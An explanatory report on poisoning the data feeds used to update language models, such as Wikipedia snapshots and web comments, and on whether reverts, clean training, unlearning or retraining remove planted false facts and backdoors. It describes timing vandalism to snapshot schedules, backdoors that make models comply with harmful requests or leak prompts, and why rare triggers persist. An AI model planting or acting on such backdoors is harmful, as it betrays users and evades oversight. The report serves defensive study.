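# Data poisoning of model update pipelines and whether later corrections remove the damage

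## Update feeds, poisoned entries and the different kinds of correction

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model and its parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are vulnerable to data poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web, some of which almost anyone can write or edit.

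The exposure also recurs, because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training data. Developers therefore go back for newer material, such as later web crawls, later copies of Wikipedia and lists of changed facts. An update feed is a changing source that developers regularly draw on for this material, and a poisoned entry is an item someone places in the feed to change what a model learns. Editors find and revert many poisoned entries, but by then a copy may already be in a dataset, and some weeks later in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows one entry through copying, training, a revert at the source and the next update. The evidence on what a correction removes comes instead from separate measurements of sources, theory, controlled training runs and deployed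 products.

### From source to model

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that has run since 2007 and releases a new dump roughly every month. Each dump is a snapshot, a copy of the source at one time. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 of these dumps, from May 2013 to July 2024, to simulate a model that developers keep up to date. For each month they extracted the plain text, applied rule-based quality filters and removed near-duplicate pages. They trained a model on the first month and then on each later month in turn, with the same next-word objective, a process called continual pre-training. Their best recipes came close to the performance of a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

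Those recipes relied on replay, which mixes older dumps into each new round of training to keep the model from forgetting them. In one version, the current month supplies half the training text and all earlier months share the other half equally. By the fifty-first month, each of the fifty older dumps still supplies 1% of the text. Li and colleagues were not studying attacks, but with replay, a poisoned entry in an old dump can come back at any later update unless somebody deletes it from the stored copy.

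Filtering can also discard a correction. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, partly because removing them across months might throw out pages that were mostly unchanged but had a few key facts edited. A page that an editor has just repaired can fit that description. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models on a dataset deduplicated in the same way. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in their dumps were new to the crawl and the rest were revisits, so a page could enter the training data once in its poisoned form and again in its repaired form. Öncel and colleagues think five of the six models improved even on questions about events before their original cutoff because the revisited pages refreshed facts the models had already learned. Revisits would presumably refresh a repaired fact too, and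 equally a false one that no editor had noticed.

Some researchers train only on what has changed. *TemporalWiki* (2022) describes a corpus made from the differences between consecutive Wikipedia snapshots, and warns that not every edit reflects a change in the world. *When to Review* (2026) uses inserted sentences and the new version of altered passages, in one case from snapshots two months apart. Such a feed selects a poisoned entry because the false sentence is new text. Whether it also selects the correction depends on the kind of edit. If the attacker replaced a true date with a false one, the revert is also a change, so the true date becomes training text at the next update. If the attacker added a whole false paragraph, the revert only deletes it, and a corpus of additions then contains nothing to contradict the paragraph. A length filter can also exclude corrections. *Carpe Diem*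 (2023) keeps only articles whose updated part is longer than 500 characters, so a long false passage would pass the filter but a one-line correction would not.

Two other routes avoid training on running text. The first is knowledge editing, which directly changes a model's weights to alter a single stored fact. *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) compared the state of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, in January 2021 and February 2023, sorted its facts into new, obsolete and static, and evaluated methods that insert, replace or remove single facts in a model. The second route is retrieval, in which the system looks up passages in an outside store when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* describes ERASE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead checks the store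 whenever a new document arrives, deciding which related entries to keep, rewrite or delete.

### One false date, followed through time

In a hypothetical case, an encyclopedia article gives 1962 as the year a bridge opened. At 12:00 an attacker changes the year to 1926, and at 12:20 an automatic process copies the article into a snapshot. At 12:25 an editor notices the false date and reverts the change. Six weeks later a developer trains a model on the snapshot.

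| Place | Wrong from | Wrong until |
|---|---|---|
| The live article | 12:00 | 12:25 the same day |
| The snapshot | 12:20 | somebody alters or discards the copy |
| The model's weights | training, six weeks later | later training or an edit changes them |

The article was wrong for 25 minutes. The other two errors do not end automatically, and the error in the weights begins about six weeks after the article was corrected. A retrieval system that reads the live article would have been wrong for the same 25 minutes, while one that loads its store from snapshots would stay wrong until the next load. The last row assumes that training on the entry changes the model's answer, but one copy of one date among billions of words may well have no effect.

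*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes when an attacker can poison a source that is copied at intervals, with Wikipedia as the main example. If moderators need time Δ to catch a malicious edit and the copy is made at time *t*, any malicious edit between *t* − Δ and *t* ends up in the snapshot, and a later revert does not remove it from that snapshot. For example, if Δ is 25 minutes and the copy is made at 12:20, a malicious edit made between 11:55 and 12:20 is included, but one made at 11:50 is reverted before the copy.

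### Access and aims

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge but can change the content at a few web addresses, and that everyone else involved behaves honestly. Some attackers control an address for as long as they like, for instance by buying a domain that its owner let lapse. Others have only a few minutes on a page that anyone can edit. Later stages of training are harder to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on fine-tuning data or an agent's memory require access that an ordinary web user lacks, whereas text on the open web can reach pre-training without such access.

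Experiments differ in how much data the attacker can poison. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly allowed 0.1% of the pre-training text, or a billion tokens (word fragments) in every trillion, with no control over the order of training and no knowledge of the model's design. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of documents, and found that 250 were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A larger clean corpus did not protect the bigger models, so on this evidence defenders should count surviving poisoned documents rather than measure their share of the corpus.

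NIST sorts attackers' goals into breaking a system's availability, corrupting its outputs, and extracting private information. For correction, it matters more whether the attack plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors, designed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the confidential text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. Their fourth attack used no trigger and taught models false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, which could affect any user who asked about the subject.

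A false fact is easier to notice and contradict than a backdoor. Any reader who knows the right answer can spot it, and the truth is usually written down somewhere, so later training text may well contradict it. Ordinary testing will not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Ordinary text will not contradict it either, because nobody writes pages showing the correct response to a cue they have never heard of. An attacker can also delete a true statement instead of adding a false one. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that almost all the literature deals with insertion or substitution, and they called deletion understudied. This gap matters when the feed is an encyclopedia from which anyone can delete text.

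### Five corrections

A source revert is an edit that restores the source to its state before the poisoned entry. Later snapshots will be clean unless the entry returns, but the revert does not change earlier snapshots or any model's weights. A developer who trains next year on the archived copy from 12:20 will still have the false date in the training data.

Clean continuation is later training on data that neither repeats nor contradicts the poisoned entry. This training does not target the false association, but it changes the model's weights and may weaken the association as a result. Any model that goes through routine updates undergoes clean continuation, whether or not anyone knows of an attack. Souly and colleagues simulated it by planting a backdoor in a partly trained model and then training for at least 1,700 more steps on unpoisoned data.

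Truthful correction is later training on true statements that contradict the poisoned entry, so it pushes directly against the false answer. A source revert can lead to truthful correction if the next update includes the repaired article and the filters let it through. In the invented case, the model would then train on 1962 after training on 1926. The nearest equivalent for a backdoor is to train the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal behaviour, which requires the developer to know the trigger.

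Removal is meant to eliminate the influence of the poisoned data themselves. The more thorough method is retraining, in which the developer goes back to a point before the poisoned entries were introduced and trains again without the identified data. Machine unlearning takes less computation because it changes the trained model to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Both methods require someone to find the poisoned entries first. If the developer replays a mirror site or an older dump that contains an overlooked copy, the poison re-enters the retrained model's data.

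Reversing a knowledge edit corrects a false fact that entered the model through a direct change to its weights, for example from a poisoned stream of database corrections. A developer who saved the earlier weights can restore them exactly, but loses every edit made since. Without a saved copy, the developer has to work out what the edit altered or write a second edit over the first.

### Measuring what is left

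The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues define persistence through it. Take a poisoned model *M*, apply some modification δ, such as fine-tuning or a defence, and measure again:

persistence under δ = attack success rate of δ(*M*)

This measures the attack only after the correction, so an attack that fell from 100% to 40% gets the same score as one that was at 40% all along. Any claim about the correction's effect therefore also requires the figure from before it.

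Their review of 65 papers uses "persistence" in three senses. Some papers count more than once: 35 concern survival despite defences, many of which screen suspicious inputs without changing the weights, 23 concern survival through further training or fine-tuning, and 20 concern survival when the model moves to a different task. A claim that poisoning persists therefore means little without knowing which sense is meant. The second sense is the relevant one for model updates, and the results there conflict. Fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed backdoors triggered by headlines about future events, but backdoors in code generation survived it.

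A high success rate is also not enough to show that a backdoor's trigger causes the behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and also reported how often it stayed in English without the trigger and how often it did so after a similar cue. The same checks matter after a correction, because training that suppressed the switch by making the model worse at German would also lower the success rate.

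False facts call for a finer instrument, because a model can lean towards a false answer without yet giving it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a true and a false answer to the same question:

ΔLL = log *p*(true answer) − log *p*(false answer)

A positive ΔLL means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.03. Then ΔLL is about 3.0. If poisoning changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, ΔLL drops to about −0.7. If a correction then brings them to 0.30 and 0.29, ΔLL is positive again. Counting only how many questions have a positive ΔLL would record this as a full repair, although nearly all of the original margin is still gone. Longer answers also tend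 to score lower, because the log-probabilities add up over the answer's tokens, so the change in ΔLL on a given question is safer evidence than its sign. Churina and colleagues separately sort the model's written answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, which distinguishes a model that now gives the false answer from one that no longer gives a clear answer.

All of these figures need a matched control, a model trained in the same way and for as long but without the poison. Zhang and colleagues define an attack as persistent if, after the model's later training as a chatbot, it still has a measurable effect relative to unpoisoned models. Churina and colleagues match their controls for length of training. Öncel and colleagues found that an ordinary update with no planted poison changed the answers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from right to wrong on 8.5% of the true-or-false questions about events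 before its cutoff, and from wrong to right on 8.2%, so its overall accuracy hardly moved. Without a control, an experimenter could have attributed the new errors to an attack and the new right answers to a correction.

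## How often a poisoned entry is copied before it is reverted

A revert keeps a poisoned entry out of a snapshot only if it happens before the entry is copied. Carlini and colleagues measured how quickly Wikipedia editors reverted bad edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They considered it unethical to plant false edits and time the response, so they used the public edit history. They counted an edit as a revert if its comment contained a word editors commonly use for reverting, assumed that the edit just before it was the bad one, and took the time between the two as the bad edit's lifetime.

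On the English Wikipedia, about half of reverted vandalism edits lasted less than five minutes, about 32% lasted more than an hour, and about 10% lasted more than a day. The real lifetimes are probably somewhat longer, because when a harmless edit came between the vandalism and the revert, the method measured from the harmless edit.

### The chance of landing in a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues imagined an attacker who can predict roughly when the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, will copy each article, and who makes one attempt per article. They estimated the share of attempts that would succeed as

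share included = average over all articles of *e* × (1 − *r*)

Here *e* is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes too late, and *r* is the chance that an editor reverts it before the copy. To use invented numbers, if the edit came in time on 10% of articles, and each of those edits had a 35% chance of being reverted before the copy, the share would be 0.1 × 0.65, or 6.5%. Carlini and colleagues also calculated 6.5% for the English Wikipedia, using article-by-article data.

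That figure is far below the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour, because they assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the copying time was uncertain. They knew only an interval within which Wikimedia had copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and was still live when it ended.

Other simplifications in the calculation favour the attacker. It leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offending IP addresses, and it uses the timing that turned out best in hindsight. Carlini and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But limits on rapid editing hardly matter to someone who only wants to change the date of one bridge, and repeated attempts on the same article would raise the chance of success.

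A vandal who ignores the copying schedule is much less likely to have an edit copied than an attacker who times edits to it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a revert took 2.5 hours on average, and in 2022 Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, or about every 365 hours. An edit made at a random moment would therefore have had about a 0.7% chance (2.5/365) of being live when Wikimedia copied the article.

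For 35 other languages, the same method gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The main reason is that a small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so an attacker can better predict the timing; slower editors matter less. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be artefacts, since infrequent edits leave wide intervals for the copying time, and this uncertainty again lowers the estimate. The results matter because developers of multilingual models often rely heavily on Wikipedia; for example, the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia.

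### How long the copy lasts

Carlini and colleagues write that a snapshot made before the revert will contain the malicious text "forever". This is true of the file, but a dataset loses the text when its maintainers rebuild it from a snapshot made after the revert. In the bridge example, a dataset rebuilt from each snapshot of current articles would have had the wrong date for at most 19 days under the 2022 schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also offers a stream of changes that customers can use to update a collection of articles without rebuilding it.

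Even the original dump file may not stay online for long. According to corpus-wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia*, a set of undated third-party notes with an example from 2020, Wikimedia's main servers kept only the last seven dumps. However, other sites mirror the dumps, and people make datasets from them that nobody updates. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of Wikipedia pages with an empty description file. The copy's preview opens with page versions from 2002 and 2003, and the site listed 67 downloads in a month. Anyone who trains on such a copy cannot easily tell which reverts came after it.

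Wikimedia publishes the full history of articles as well as their current text. A revert adds a new version to the history without removing the bad one, so the poisoned entry appears in every later full-history snapshot unless Wikipedia's administrators suppress the bad version. A developer who extracted text from all versions would therefore find the 1926 date in next year's file too.

### Copying in random order, or waiting a day

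Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for Wikimedia to keep more bad edits out of its snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker cannot know when a particular article will be copied. If copying takes 24 hours and the average bad edit lasts 2.5 hours, the snapshot will miss the edit with probability 1 − 2.5/24, so they estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The false date in the bridge article was live for 25 minutes, so it would have a 25/1,440, or 1.7%, chance of being copied.

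The 2.5-hour average is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. If 10% of bad edits last at least a day and another 22% last at least an hour, the average must be at least about 2.6 hours, and much higher if some edits last for weeks. The 89.5% figure is therefore probably somewhat optimistic. A random order also does not protect against ordinary vandalism, which isn't timed to the copy.

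Alternatively, Wikimedia could copy the bridge article at 12:20 as before, but wait a day before publishing the snapshot and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime. The published snapshot would then include the 12:25 revert and give 1962. Based on the figures from 2021 and 2022, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would get through. This works against both timed attacks and ordinary vandalism. Wikimedia would have to accept changes only from trusted editors during the wait, because otherwise an attacker could use it to remove good text.

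Neither change would help much with articles that few people watch, or with an attacker who uses several accounts to put the false text back after each revert. Very gradual edits that look reasonable to human readers would also get through. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness and their proposals, and researchers there acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

A different check works for datasets that are lists of web addresses, where each user downloads the content separately. The maintainers can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the original content, and users can discard anything that no longer matches. Six of the datasets in the study adopted this. But web content also changes for innocent reasons, so the check can discard harmless content too. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only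 1.1 million still matched. If the original content was already poisoned, the check would accept the poisoned version and reject a corrected one.

### Wikimedia's dumps and feeds in 2026

Wikimedia has since changed how it makes its dumps. In January 2026 it decided to publish a new set of content files, mark some of the old ones as deprecated and stop making the mid-month copy, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to the new files. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how staff generate these files from a table of stored page versions, with the stated aim of making the service more dependable.

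Nothing in either ticket suggests that Wikimedia adopted a random order or a waiting period as a defence. Even so, the 6.5% estimate may not apply to the new files, because it is based on a different copying process. Staff said they had no plans to end the old process for one of the old files, which contains the current text of articles.

Monthly copying halves the number of snapshots a bad edit can get into, which lowers the ordinary vandal's chance to about 0.3% per edit, by the same arithmetic as before. But each snapshot also stays the newest for longer, so if the false bridge date gets into one, developers who download the latest dump will receive it for a whole month.

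Customers who need fresher text can use Wikimedia Enterprise. Its *Data Model and Data Dictionary* describes snapshots of whole projects, a lookup for single articles, and a real-time stream that sends the latest version of an article whenever somebody edits it. Every event in the stream is an update, a deletion or a change of visibility, so a revert arrives as an ordinary update. When the editor restores 1962 at 12:25, the customer receives the full text of the repaired article. A customer who always keeps the version with the highest revision number will then have the right date.

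The update sent after a revert is enough for a retrieval system that stores only current articles, but not for a developer who has already copied the false version into a training file, because it includes no instruction to withdraw that version. The only information it gives about the version it replaces is the revision number and length. To find out that the edit was a revert, the developer has to check the editor's comment and the edit's tags, or compare the text with older copies.

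Wikimedia Enterprise gives its customers revert-risk scores, which are a model's estimates of the probability that editors will revert an edit. In a sample record from April 2026, a bot's formatting edit has a score of 16%, and a record in Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* has a score of 74%. Customers can use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next version. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* explains that the service does not present these signals as filters or as verdicts on good and bad edits, so customers have to make that decision themselves. Anyone with a free account can also get the scores by downloading the monthly snapshots.

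The service now also scores Wikidata edits, but its Wikidata feeds are still in beta and not recommended for production. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, staff made the scores optional so an event still goes out if the scoring system fails to respond. Customers who filter by score therefore can't assume that a missing score means a low one.

Anyone with the full edit history can also check afterwards which versions were reverted, without Wikimedia's help. Joubert (2026) did something similar for the French Wikipedia in *WPTokens*, although to study how contributors write together and not to train models. Using the history file of 1 April 2026, Joubert marked a version as a revert if its text was identical to one of the 15 versions before it, and marked the versions in between as reverted. Joubert left both kinds out of the data on sentences to exclude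 vandalism and its removal. Reverted versions made up 5.3% of the 153.6 million versions, and the reverts brought the total excluded to 9.0%.

Comparing texts finds some reverts that a search through comments would miss, such as when an editor types 1962 back in without explanation. But if the editor also fixes a comma, the result matches no earlier version, and the false sentence stays in the data as an ordinary sentence that somebody later changed. The method also cannot exclude a bad edit that nobody had reverted by 1 April. The 8.2 million reverted versions in just under 25 years amount to about 38 an hour. If they lasted 2.5 hours on average, as on the English Wikipedia, then roughly a hundred edits that editors would later revert were live at any given moment. A snapshot would contain all of these edits, though not all would be vandalism, and a developer would need to check it against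 a later history file to remove them.

### Wikidata and the edits nobody notices

A false entry in Wikidata can reach users quickly, because search engines and voice assistants draw on it. In 2017 a vandal changed the national anthem of Bulgaria to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhone users who asked for the anthem got that answer. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and describes a model that predicts which Wikidata edits editors will revert. The results suggest that a service that uses Wikidata could catch 90% of the edits that are later reverted by holding back the 9% with the highest scores. To catch 99%, it would have to hold back 29%. These figures come from a test on three months of edits kept out of the model's training data.

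The data from Trokhymovych and colleagues contain 4.8 million Wikidata edits that people made by hand between September 2021 and September 2023. Editors had reverted 7.9% of the edits in the training set and 6.2% of those in the test set, but these are not the rates at which editors revert Wikidata edits in general. Because reverts are rare, the researchers kept every reverted edit and added only five others for each. They also discarded 57.7% of the reverted edits, either because users had undone their own work or because the edits belonged to edit wars, in which users repeatedly revert one another. If they discarded these edits last, this procedure alone would produce a rate of 0.423/5.423, or 7.8%, whatever the true rate was.

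The Wikipedia figures may also include edits that users reverted themselves, since Carlini and colleagues describe no step that removes them. Users who undo their own edits usually do so soon afterwards, so if the data contain many such cases, the figures underestimate how long vandalism lasts.

In the Wikidata sample, editors reverted 11% of edits that inserted something, 29% of those that changed something and 35% of those that removed something. All three figures are higher than the overall rates, so Trokhymovych and colleagues must have counted them on another basis, perhaps before discarding any edits. The rate was 19% for text in English and 3.7% for text in Swedish. People may write fewer bad entries in Swedish, or fewer people may check them. Similarly, people may make insertions in good faith more often than removals, or false insertions may be harder to spot. Revert rates are consistent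 with either explanation because they include only the bad edits that somebody noticed. However, Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism on Wikidata lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English, which suggests that at least part of the difference between languages comes from a lack of people checking.

Even an expert cannot always tell whether an edit should be reverted. Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 edits as ones to keep or revert, because the community's own record might include bad edits not yet reverted and good ones reverted by mistake. The editor was unsure about 245 of them. The sample deliberately covered the whole range of risk scores, so the share of unsure cases would probably be lower among ordinary edits.

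All the Wikipedia figures, including the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour and the 90% that a one-day wait would catch, leave out edits that nobody notices, because those have no revert time. The 6.5% is therefore an estimate for crude edits that editors recognise. An unnoticed edit will be in every snapshot until someone corrects it, so its author does not need to time it. For a plausible false date in an article that few people read, the chance of being copied may be close to 100%.

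### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia keeps a public record of its reverts, but most of the web does not. Carlini and colleagues point out that a crawl such as Common Crawl has neither a trusted version to compare pages with nor a curator who could detect malicious changes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections as one way for outsiders to add text to these pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in a training set. It multiplies the share of pages that have comments, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of those pages that pass the filters.

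| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, so the estimate is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction and do not explain the difference. They found the share of pages with comments by scanning 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl dump. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words, instead of posting on the sites themselves. They then passed the pages through the open tools behind Dolma 3, a public training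 dataset. They used a private test site to confirm that a posted comment appears in the page a crawler would collect.

The filters removed most of the pages, but mostly for reasons other than the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and poisoned pages 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters evaluate the page as a whole, so a good page passes even with a short poisoned comment on it. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results, but this did not significantly improve survival.

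Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of a web crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Counting documents understates Wikipedia's influence, because developers sometimes repeat it several times in their training data, and any poisoned article would be repeated with it. Wikimedia Enterprise notes such repetition in the Pile, another public dataset. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues, allowing for a lower chance, estimate between 100,000 and a million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting.

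The 3.4% may be too high, because a page with comments does not necessarily accept one from a stranger. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that required no account. If only those pages counted and the other shares stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show. The formula has no term for site owners deleting spam after it is posted, and Graf and colleagues did not measure how quickly they do so, so web comments have no equivalent of Wikipedia's revert times. The result also depends on one dataset's filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

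Crawled data includes only some of what outsiders can put on a page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. The crawl does capture comments, which are part of the page itself, and in further experiments poisoned comments shifted the preferences of models trained on them.

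Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. A false claim that one product or company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents. The trigger of a backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests survived in only 6.7%, and strings of gibberish in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of these triggers before training but leave most of the false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original.

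A simpler defence is to strip comments out of pages before training, or to filter them separately from the main text. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier. That would give site owners time to delete them, much as a one-day wait would give Wikipedia's editors time to revert. But when a comment is missing from a later crawl, a developer usually can't tell whether the owner removed it as false, removed it as spam or just redesigned the page.

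## What learning theory predicts about how long an error lasts

Learning theory gives a first estimate of how much of a poisoned entry's effect clean continuation removes, and how quickly.

### The simplest case

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. As a simplified example that leaves out most of what happens in a real network, suppose that the loss on clean data is quadratic, like a smooth bowl, and that the weights are at the bottom. Training on a poisoned entry then moves them a distance *d* in some direction, which raises the loss on clean data by ½λ*d*², where λ is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the bowl rises in that direction.

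The slope at that point is λ*d*, and each clean training step moves the weights downhill by the slope times a step size η. One clean step therefore leaves a displacement of

*d* − ηλ*d* = (1 − ηλ)*d*

and *n* clean steps leave (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of the original. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the half-life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − ηλ) steps, or roughly 0.69/(ηλ) when ηλ is small. With η = 0.01, the results are:

| Curvature λ | Factor per clean step | Half-life | Left after 690 steps |
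|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | about 69 steps | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.99999 | about 69,000 steps | 99.3% |
| 0 | 1 | none, because it never decays | 100% |

The curvature depends on the clean data. For example, a linear model might have an input that is 1 when a certain code word appears in the text and 0 otherwise. If the code word never appears in clean data, changing that input's weight does not affect the loss, so λ is 0 and clean training never changes the weight. More generally, training on later data erases an error only in directions where changing the weights would alter the model's predictions on those data. A backdoor could therefore last indefinitely if its trigger never occurs in ordinary text.

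The false bridge date is a less clear case. Later text may never mention when the bridge opened, but it will mention other bridges, other dates and the same town, and the model probably uses some of the same weights for those. The error would then partly fade, though some of it could remain.

An error spread over several directions has no single half-life. If half of it lies in a direction with λ = 1 and the other half in one with λ = 0.001, about 75% remains after 69 steps and about 50% still remains after 690. Extrapolating from only the first hundred steps would therefore predict that the error disappears far sooner than it does.

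The wrong answer can also disappear well before the displacement does. In an example with invented numbers, a clean model's log-probability for 1962, the true date, is 1.0 higher than for 1926, and poisoning lowers this margin by 3.0, to −2.0. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the displacement, the margin is −0.5 after one half-life, so the false date is still more probable. After two half-lives the margin is +0.25, and the true date is more probable even though a quarter of the shift remains.

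### Where deep networks differ

The loss of a deep network is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. A direction in which the loss on clean data is flat may become steep after more training, and a steep one may become flat. Developers also usually lower the learning rate, or step size, during a run. A lower rate slows the decay of old errors, but it also means that a new poisoned entry initially moves the weights less.

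Most developers of language models use an optimiser called AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients instead of taking steps in proportion to the slope. A weak but steady gradient can therefore move a weight almost as far as a strong one, so errors in directions of low curvature may fade faster than the table suggests.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) treats the weights as a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, which gives a half-life of about 23,000 steps. So even an error in a completely flat direction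 would fade slowly under AdamW, but it would stop fading once the learning rate reached zero.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that models forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict. They took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open language model, and trained it on benchmark questions repeated four times, which raised its accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps on clean data, 87% of that gain was gone, leaving about two points. They also infer from the training settings of Meta's Llama 3 405B that it had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training. But benchmark questions are written in ordinary language, so training on clean text changes the model along many of the same directions. A backdoor with a rare trigger might fade only at the slower rate set by weight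 decay.

The timing of a poisoned entry matters too, and a model does not always retain the last data best. Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate of a 610-million-parameter model to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had its lowest loss on some batches from before the cut, because later batches barely changed the weights. The moving average overstated the influence of early batches, so they added a correction for how far training had progressed. They attribute the overstatement to later changes in the rest of the network, which make an update less effective at reducing the loss on its own batch. The optimiser also matters, and *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) describes a variant of AdamW that makes a model retain training batches for longer.

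### Forgetting curves for injected facts

Chang, Park and colleagues made an early direct measurement in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained OLMo models. They presented 40 passages ten times word for word, a hundred steps apart, another 40 ten times in varied wording, and the last 40 only once. They then trained on ordinary text for 1,500 steps and measured how much of each fact's peak gain in log-probability remained. Ordinary text is unlikely to contradict facts about invented subjects, so the experiment tested clean continuation.

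The remaining share fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper calls this a power law, but a power law gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. In the 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, passages repeated word for word lost about 25% of their peak gain with each tenfold increase in steps. If this trend continued, the gain would reach zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The table compares a line drawn from those two figures with an exponential curve that matches it at 100 steps.

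| Steps after the peak | Share left, logarithmic line | Share left, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 95% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 10% | practically 0% |

The simple exponential would thus have been badly wrong by step 1,000, when about a third of the gain remained. The result is still consistent with the quadratic picture, because a sum of many exponentials can produce such a line. If an error is spread evenly over directions whose curvatures span a wide logarithmic range, each tenfold increase in steps removes the error from the next tenfold range of curvature, and the total falls by the same amount each time. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their estimate of when the gain reaches zero is also uncertain, because it lies more than fifteen times beyond the period they measured.

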